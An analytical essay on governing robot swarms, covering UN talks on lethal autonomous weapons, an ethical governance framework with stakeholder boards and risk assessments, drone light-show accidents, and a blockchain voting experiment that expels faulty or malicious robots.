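The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, their Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said the result was well below its expectations and that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the text weaker than the discussions had allowed, but still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

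Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish a draft protocol, a binding addition to the Convention, in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador proposed 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

That majority was not enough to secure a treaty mandate in Geneva. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss presidency called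 the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, adds that the experts must work "by consensus", so the states that prevented a treaty mandate can also block the text.

Russia argued at the September meeting that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. A drone that reliably recognises a tank may do less damage than an artillery barrage, but a treaty with limits on area, time and targets could still permit such drones. If each state sets its own standard of control, victims have no common standard by which to show that an attacker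 fell short.

Making limits legally binding would matter most for attacks that nobody observes. If a treaty limited autonomous attacks to one hour and a group of drones was still attacking after two, the state that launched them would be in breach, regardless of what the drones detected or the commander intended. Investigators would need to know only when the drones were launched and when they last struck. A voluntary one-hour limit would at best help a court judge which precautions were feasible.

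Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the US secretary of defense to update the directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

### Whether the draft text covers swarms

An earlier version of the experts' text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, never mentions swarms. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful". Many of its provisions would nevertheless apply to an armed swarm, and they raise questions that do not arise for one drone:

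| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What is unclear for a swarm |
|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Whether the number applies to each drone or to the group |
| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | Whether drones change the mission when they reassign targets among themselves |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-deactivation or self-destruction | How to reach drones that have lost contact, and what happens to people below when all of them shut down at once |
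| Test the weapon, including in realistic simulations | Whether states must test the whole group at its full size |

The draft also prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. This may be the most important provision for swarms, because it applies to the attack's effects rather than the machine's design. An army that had tested only single drones would find it hard to show that it could anticipate what a hundred would do together.

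By July 2026, the draft had been weakened by the loss of the provision that restricted these weapons to military objectives, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. But the July draft also strengthened the December version by adding a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The definition the experts adopted in September is wide enough to cover a swarm. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the new wording also covers looser networks, in which one machine detects a target, another confirms it and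 a third attacks. The machines in these roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to determine in advance what belongs to the weapon.

The effect of a limit on engagements depends on whether a treaty counts each drone or the whole group as a weapon system. If each system were allowed two strikes without human approval, ten drones could make 20 strikes if counted separately but only two if counted as a group. The same problem arises in European machinery law, which has to treat the courier robots as either 500 products or one. Counting the group as the weapon would protect civilians better, because a state could not gain more permitted strikes by launching more drones. But drones that have lost contact with one another cannot keep a common count, so the commander would have to divide the two strikes among them before launch, leaving eight of the ten with none.

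## A proposed system of ethical governance for swarms

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for machines and weapons without swarms in mind, so some swarm researchers have proposed rules of their own. Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, list ten questions that engineers should answer satisfactorily before they deploy a swarm. Four concern the project as a whole: whether this is an ethical use of a swarm, whether it complies with the law, whether anyone can analyse its failures, and whether users can prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six form pairs, with one question about the single robot and one about the group:

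| | Robot level | Swarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Can one robot hurt people, animals or the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Behavioural harm | Can one robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Security | Can someone hack one robot? | Can someone subvert the group's behaviour? |

Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to a hypothetical swarm of 100 small floating robots, which spread across a harbour and light up to show where the water is polluted. Each robot has to be too big for a seabird to swallow and too small to damage a boat. But a hundred of them could still damage boats by piling up in one place. An attacker could also mislead the swarm without hacking any of its robots, by putting a fake pollutant in the water. An engineer who checked only the security of individual robots would miss this danger,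 because every robot would still report its reading correctly.

The answers also need checking against one another. An operator stops the harbour swarm by broadcasting a message that sends all the robots to one area for collection, which could create the pile-up that the swarm-level question is meant to prevent. Hunt and Hauert also do not specify who decides whether an answer is satisfactory.

### From the first idea to the scrapyard

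Winfield, Hauert and colleagues used the ten questions as the principles of their 2025 framework and added people to judge the answers. A company or university with an idea for a swarm first presents it to a group made up of its own engineers and managers and other stakeholders, such as residents, local officials, lawyers, regulators and environmental groups. The group considers whether the swarm would be ethical and beneficial, and may reject the idea outright. If the group accepts it, the engineers write the requirements with the group's concerns in mind.

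A team of engineers and stakeholders then carries out an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for psychological, social and environmental harms as well as physical ones. A courier robot that never touches anyone could still do ethical harm by filming people's homes. The method comes from BS 8611, a British standard that describes 20 ethical hazards and advises how to reduce each risk and check that the remedy works. BSI (2023), its publisher, counts physical hazards as ethical ones too but leaves their safety requirements to other standards.

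BS 8611 offers guidance but sets no pass mark. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, an article on the previous edition, nobody could claim to comply with that edition. A city considering whether to admit a swarm would therefore have no certificate to ask for and would have to read the assessment itself.

For a swarm, the team follows the same procedure as for a single robot but looks for hazards at both the robot and swarm levels. Winfield and colleagues concede that the process is subjective and may miss risks, so they want people from different backgrounds to take part. Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters. In *GPT versus Humans*, Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues (2024) held workshops on groups of robots that use language models. The 16 human experts put more emphasis on new themes such as deviance and unethical conduct by companies,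 while a team of GPT agents mostly raised concerns already in published guidelines. Today's models might do better, but a human team that only worked through a published list would have the same weakness.

Engineers next design the robots, the group's behaviour, the operators' interface and the equipment for launching, charging and recovering the swarm. They test the design in simulation and with real robots. They also verify both the single robot and the group, and AERoS could supply a method for this. The assessment team then checks that the design includes the safeguards the team asked for and has created no new risks. If anything fails, the engineers revise the design and test it again.

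Before deployment, stakeholders oversee manufacture and installation, and operators learn how to control the swarm and what values informed its design. Once the swarm is working, it logs what each robot senses and does, how the robots are distributed, and every operator intervention. These records should include the name of the person who intervened, since the log of the OFFSET exercise did not show which of two commanders had issued a command.

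Operators can remove a faulty robot from the swarm, repair it and put it back. After an accident that causes harm, they may have to withdraw the whole swarm. After a near miss, they have to decide whether the swarm can safely keep working during the investigation.

Investigators then establish what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield and colleagues knew of no research on investigating swarm accidents, and suggest starting from work on social robots. A swarm investigation would also have to reconstruct how the robots affected one another. To investigate the courier robots that blocked the hospital entrance, investigators could simulate the afternoon with and without the rule that makes robots wait where others are waiting. Because swarms are stochastic, investigators would need many runs. If a crowd formed in 60 of 100 runs with the rule and 2 of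 100 without it, they could conclude that the rule made the blockage much more likely, although not that it caused this particular one.

Longo adds that, to help explain the part people played, reviewers should distinguish between overload or lack of skill, culpable rule-breaking, and reasonable disagreement about the rule itself. The first might call for more staff, the second for a penalty, and the third for a better rule.

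When a swarm is retired, its owner looks for a new use for the robots and recycles them if there is none. Winfield and colleagues discuss this stage in terms of sustainability, but it also affects accountability. A person injured in the swarm's last week may have three years to sue under European product law, but the framework sets no period for keeping the logs.

### The governance board

A governance board oversees the swarm while it operates. It consists of representatives of the stakeholder groups, the leader of the operations team and one or more independent experts, one of whom chairs it. The board can require changes to the operation if it finds serious safety problems or a breach of the agreed values. It also appoints the independent team that investigates an accident, although Winfield and colleagues expect the regulator, if there is one, to start the investigation.

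A new swarm starts on probation. The board monitors the swarm closely on a dashboard that shows summaries and gives access to the detailed logs. When unexpected behaviour has become rare enough, the board ends the probation and monitors less closely. A serious accident puts the swarm back on probation.

The framework does not define "rare enough", and the answer depends on how long the board can watch the swarm. Suppose a swarm works around the clock for three months, or about 2,160 hours, without a serious incident. If such incidents occur at random, the board can be 95 per cent confident only that they happen less than once every 720 hours, or about once a month. Near misses are more frequent, so they would give the board an earlier warning.

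An accident also should not be the only reason for returning to probation. In the simple model of the courier swarm, the crowd at the hospital grows without limit once the swarm has more than 625 robots. A board that relaxed its oversight at 500 robots should watch closely again before the swarm grows or receives new software.

The board may have difficulty judging its own mistakes. If it ended the probation too early and someone was then hurt, its members would choose the investigators and receive their report. Another body, such as the city or a regulator, should appoint the investigators in that case.

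### Thirty firefighting aircraft over California

Winfield and colleagues apply their risk assessment to four invented swarms:

| Swarm | Number of robots | A danger from the group | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers for local communities | Several for each building or street | Robots gather and block a road or entrance | Control rules that prevent gathering |
| Firefighting aircraft | 30 | Aircraft collide | A safe fallback, such as loitering |
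| Floating pollution sensors | Hundreds | Robots clump together into "robot-bergs" | Rules that keep robots apart |
| Nanorobots against cancer | Trillions | Robots kill healthy cells | A command to stop and clear the swarm |

In the firefighting example, 30 large uncrewed aircraft are on duty day and night over California for three months. Each can travel 1,000 kilometres with a heavy load of extinguishing material. A small unit called the swarm fire brigade oversees them and directs their missions when they detect a fire. The assessment lists nine risks:

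| Risk | Rating | Main mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, crashes or drops in the wrong place | Medium | Verify each aircraft, provide safe fallbacks, record flight data |
| Too much trust in the swarm | Medium | Test it thoroughly and use it to assist firefighters |
| People mistake the aircraft for military drones | Medium | Distinctive markings and sound |
| Only rich countries can afford the swarm | High | Offer it worldwide through international bodies |
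| The swarm puts out a fire that someone lit on purpose | High | Require human oversight before it attacks a fire |
| Nobody knows who operates the swarm | Medium | Clear markings |
| Surveillance | Medium | Process images on board and delete them quickly |
| Use for other purposes, such as war | High | Require a separate assessment |
| Environmental cost | Low | Compare the cost with the benefit over the whole life cycle |

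The ratings reflect the authors' judgement of how likely each harm is, but not how severe it would be, so an extinguished barbecue ranks above a crash. A team deciding where to spend its money would need to consider both likelihood and severity.

Quantifying the risk would also show how it grows with the size of the swarm. Suppose half of the aircraft are in the air at any time, and each crashes on average once in 100,000 flying hours. One aircraft flies 1,080 hours in the season and has about a 1 per cent chance of crashing. The whole swarm flies 32,400 hours, so the chance of at least one crash is about 28 per cent, even if the aircraft never interfere with one another.

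The assessment contains surprisingly little on interference. The framework requires the team to examine both the individual aircraft and the group, but the table puts collisions, crashes and misplaced drops in one row. Its main remedy is to verify the individual aircraft before adding more, which would not reveal a hazard that arises only in the group. Loitering is a sensible fallback for one aircraft, but thirty loitering in smoke also need separate places to circle. The assessment does not mention crewed firefighting aircraft, which might be working in the same airspace.

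Human approval is the most important safeguard and the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of the swarm. In *Use case design for swarms of firefighting UAVs via mutual shaping* (2024), a study based on interviews with 15 firefighters from around the world, the most prominent idea was for the swarm to patrol high-risk areas and attack fires within minutes of their outbreak. If lightning started dozens of fires in one evening, a small brigade could face the same kind of backlog as Waymo's remote assistants. Winfield and colleagues suggest instead that the public mark harmless fires through an app. But an arsonist could use the app too, so somebody would have to check the reports.

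Firefighters want to make the decisions themselves. For *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020) held discussions with 23 people from three British and Spanish fire services. Fifteen preferred semi-autonomous robots, and few wanted robots to put out fires. Participants feared that a robot might, for example, open a window and feed the fire with air. They wanted a person to be responsible for such actions, and they wanted timestamped data for their own investigations.

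Sixteen of the 23 also wanted fire services involved in development from the start, which supports the framework's consultation stage. *Autonomous Drone Swarm Concept of Operations to Support Wildfire Management*, a Finnish plan for a semi-autonomous swarm, similarly drew on seven expert interviews, a workshop and a feedback session. These studies are weaker evidence for the governance board, because people who want a say in a design may not want to study a dashboard for years. The British and Spanish sessions may also have influenced their participants. Three chose "many" robots as the most useful number before the researchers, who included Winfield and Hauert, presented swarm robotics, and ten did afterwards.

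Real trials are much smaller than the California example. Firehouse's *Fire Tech Brief* describes a test of two coordinating aircraft by researchers who envisaged using 20 to 30. The University of Bristol's *University researchers help develop AI-powered drones to prevent wildfires* describes aircraft that can each carry 100 kilograms of fire retardant, detect fires automatically and send the information to the fire team. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service, which took part in that project, expects firefighters could use the technology in the coming years if regulators approve it. *Conceptual design of a wildfire emergency response system* reports that regulations still restrict autonomy, self-organisation and flights beyond the operator's sight.

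### When nobody can supervise the robots

In the cancer example, a patient at risk receives one injection of nanorobots, which then find and destroy cancer cells over the long term. Winfield and colleagues think a single nanorobot probably couldn't do noticeable harm. The danger comes from trillions of them acting together, so the robot-level questions about physical harm matter much less.

No operator can watch the robots inside the body or remove a faulty one. Winfield and colleagues propose a biological marker that would show whether the swarm was killing cancer cells or healthy ones. A clinician could send a "stop and clear" signal if the marker indicated a problem, the treatment was complete or the patient withdrew consent. Stopping the robots would still leave them in the body, so the safe state also requires clearing them.

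The command would have to be extremely reliable. If one nanorobot in a million failed to respond, a swarm of a trillion would leave a million behind. That might be harmless, because one robot can do so little, but only clinical trials could establish how many can safely remain.

Someone also has to notice that the command is needed. Winfield and colleagues consider letting the treatment run without visible feedback, to protect privacy and spare patients false alarms. A clinician would then have no reading to act on, and the patient might discover the problem only through symptoms. Some monitoring therefore has to continue, even if the patient does not see every result.

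### Whether the framework would have prevented the light-show accidents

The four swarms are fictional, so they cannot show that the framework prevents accidents. The losses in Melbourne and Orlando are a better test, but those fleets followed scripts, and Winfield and colleagues published before either accident investigation was finished.

| Failure | Step that might have caught it | How likely |
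|---|---|---|
| Melbourne: holding position was unsafe in strong wind | Swarm-level risk assessment and trials of the emergency commands | Likely |
| Melbourne: the crew did not know about the wind reading | Trials of the interface and operator training | Likely |
| Melbourne: the checklists omitted the weather drone | Stakeholder oversight of training | Possible |
| Melbourne: pressure to launch | A wind limit that the board had made binding | Possible |
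| Orlando: the pilot had no way of stopping the fleet that he trusted | A trial with the full fleet | Likely |
| Orlando: the show's centre and heading were wrong | None | Unlikely |

The framework works best against dangers that are present in the design. If a team had asked what would happen when the wind was too strong for every drone, it would probably have found that none of the emergency commands was safe for the whole fleet. That finding would have helped only if somebody could keep the fleet grounded until it had a safe command.

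The framework is less effective against mistakes made on the day of a flight. Winfield and colleagues describe deployment as a stage that a swarm passes through once, or again after an accident, but a light show is in effect a new deployment every evening, with new settings. The Orlando crew entered its settings shortly before launch, when no board would have been watching. An independent check before each flight would have been more useful, and the framework should require one whenever operators change the site or the settings.

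The missing weather drone shows a timing problem. The assessment team reviews the design before deployment, but the operators' manuals come later. A precaution in the approved plan can therefore be missing from the crew's checklist, so the team should review the finished checklist too.

The framework is stricter than the regulators were after an accident, because the swarm may not return until its operators have carried out the investigators' recommendations. Under this rule, the Melbourne fleet would have stayed on the ground until the manufacturer supplied a wind alarm, which took more than two and a half years. The Orlando company, which was flying again within four months, would have had to wait 21 months for the official findings. Such long delays would give operators a reason to resist investigations. It would be more practical to let the board accept temporary measures, such as a lower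 wind limit, while the investigators finish their work.

### Who gives the board its power

No law requires a swarm to have a governance board or a company to obey one. Winfield and colleagues cite Thilo Hagendorff's criticism that codes of AI ethics have no means of enforcement, so nothing happens to a company that ignores them. They give their own board the power to order changes, but don't explain where it would get that power.

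The board's authority could come from a permit. A city could allow courier robots on its pavements only if their owners accept the board's decisions, and withdraw the permit if they do not. The Australian approval for the Melbourne operator similarly made the company's own manual binding. A fire service could put the same condition in its contract. Without such a condition, the board depends on the goodwill of the company it is supposed to control, and its members could become a moral crumple zone.

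The authors answer criticism of the examples by saying that they meant to highlight important issues, not to analyse each swarm thoroughly. They describe the framework as a foundation that others should refine as swarms come into use. That is a fair defence of the examples, but it also means that a company could follow every step of the framework and still have no evidence that the process makes swarms safer. Such evidence would have to come from comparing swarms with and without a board, or at least from records of the dangers that boards detected in time.

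### Robots that vote on who may stay

A governance board relies on somebody knowing which robots belong to the swarm. Membership is difficult to track if robots with different owners can join and leave while the swarm is working. Some may be Byzantine robots, meaning faulty or malicious members that depart from their specification. In a courier swarm, a Byzantine robot might accept parcels and never pass them on.

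Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested a swarm that expels such robots itself. A blockchain is a shared record made of linked blocks, so old entries are very hard to alter unnoticed. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a set of rules for membership and voting that runs as a program on a blockchain. The robots in the swarm kept the blockchain themselves.

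The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what share was white, which was actually 25 per cent. "Naive" Byzantine robots always reported zero. "Smart" ones reported about 9 percentage points less than the swarm's average, because an earlier detection method ignored differences below 10 points.

The swarm expelled robots in three steps:

1. About every eight minutes, each robot examined the others' recent estimates. It suspected any three or more robots whose estimates were nearly identical, or, if there were none, robots whose estimates were unusually far from the average. If at least half of the swarm and no fewer than five robots proposed a removal, a vote began.
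2. Each robot with voting rights submitted a list of suspects.
3. The program expelled every robot that was on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it.

The original members could vote from the start, but newcomers first had to contribute a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten. This waiting period resembles the probation that the governance board imposes on a new swarm.

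Each experiment began with 12 robots and lasted an hour, with ten simulated runs for each setting. The program admitted new robots after every removal. In the second and third experiments, more robots also arrived at fixed times.

| Experiment | Byzantine robots at the start | Newcomers for each robot expelled | Share of newcomers that were Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up an infiltrated swarm | 4 | 3 | Half, on average |
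| Prevent a takeover | 0 | 2 | All |
| Grow safely | 0 | 2 | Half, on average |

The longer wait worked better. In the takeover experiment, with a wait of ten estimates, the Byzantine share rose as high as 80 per cent but fell below a third by the end. With a wait of one, it reached 100 per cent because newcomers could soon vote out the honest robots. Only the original robots could add blocks to the record, so expelling them could also halt the voting. In the growth experiment, the swarm with the longer wait ended at almost twice its original size, although it expelled some honest robots.

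These recoveries depended partly on a pause. The researchers admitted no new Byzantine robots in the last 15 minutes of each run, so that they could measure detection separately. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the number of newcomers for each robot expelled, *q* the share of newcomers that are Byzantine, and *p* the probability that an expelled robot is Byzantine. Each expulsion then changes the number of Byzantine robots by an average of

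*kq* − *p*

In the clean-up experiment, even with perfect voting (*p* = 1), each expulsion added a net 0.5 Byzantine robots (3 × 0.5 − 1). The figure is +1 in the takeover experiment and 0 in the growth experiment. A real attacker would not pause for the last 15 minutes. If half of the newcomers are Byzantine and 80 per cent of expulsions are correct, *k* has to be below 1.6. The swarm could then admit only one newcomer for each robot it expels, so it would not grow that way.

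The detection method can also expel honest robots, because their estimates become more alike as they improve, and the method has a rule against near-identical estimates. An attacker could also behave well until it had earned its vote. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots by their whole history, but the version they tested used only recent estimates.

The evidence from real robots is slight. The researchers made one run for each of four settings, starting with eight robots on one square metre of floor. Numbers fell much as they did in the simulations. But expelling a robot from the network does not move it out of the way. In a street, somebody would still have to collect an expelled courier, or it could go on blocking the hospital entrance.

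### Who answers for an admission

The robots in this experiment voted only on expulsions. The researchers set a rule beforehand that determined how many newcomers the swarm admitted, and no robot or person examined the newcomers first. So if a swarm like this let in a dangerous courier robot, the people who chose the admission rule should answer for that choice. The robot's owner should answer for its condition and for any malicious program the owner installed. The voting robots cannot be morally responsible, and their votes would have come too late to affect the admission.

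The blockchain would help investigators establish what happened by recording which robots proposed an expulsion, how each robot voted and which rule applied. It wouldn't record why they voted that way, because each robot can keep its detection method secret to stop attackers from evading it. To help investigators explain the votes without revealing these methods to attackers, owners could deposit their detection programs with the governance board, which would release them only to accident investigators.

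Zakir and colleagues propose that committees of people set the important rules for future swarms, such as the voting thresholds and the conditions for an emergency pause, and that robots handle routine votes within those rules. A delay before any rule change took effect would give people time to stop a malicious one. In the courier swarm, the six neighbourhoods could have their governance board set the rules, and the board would then answer for the admission rule. Its members would have to take part, because the rule would keep admitting robots automatically even if nobody had reviewed it for a year. Zakir and colleagues note that few people vote in many existing DAOs.

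The board would also have to hear complaints from owners. In the experiment, the robots that voted for an expulsion shared the expelled robot's tokens, the digital credits that robots need to submit estimates. If tokens were worth money in a commercial swarm, a company could profit by programming its robots to vote out a competitor's robots. An owner whose honest robot was expelled this way would need to be able to appeal to a person with the power to readmit the robot and return its tokens.
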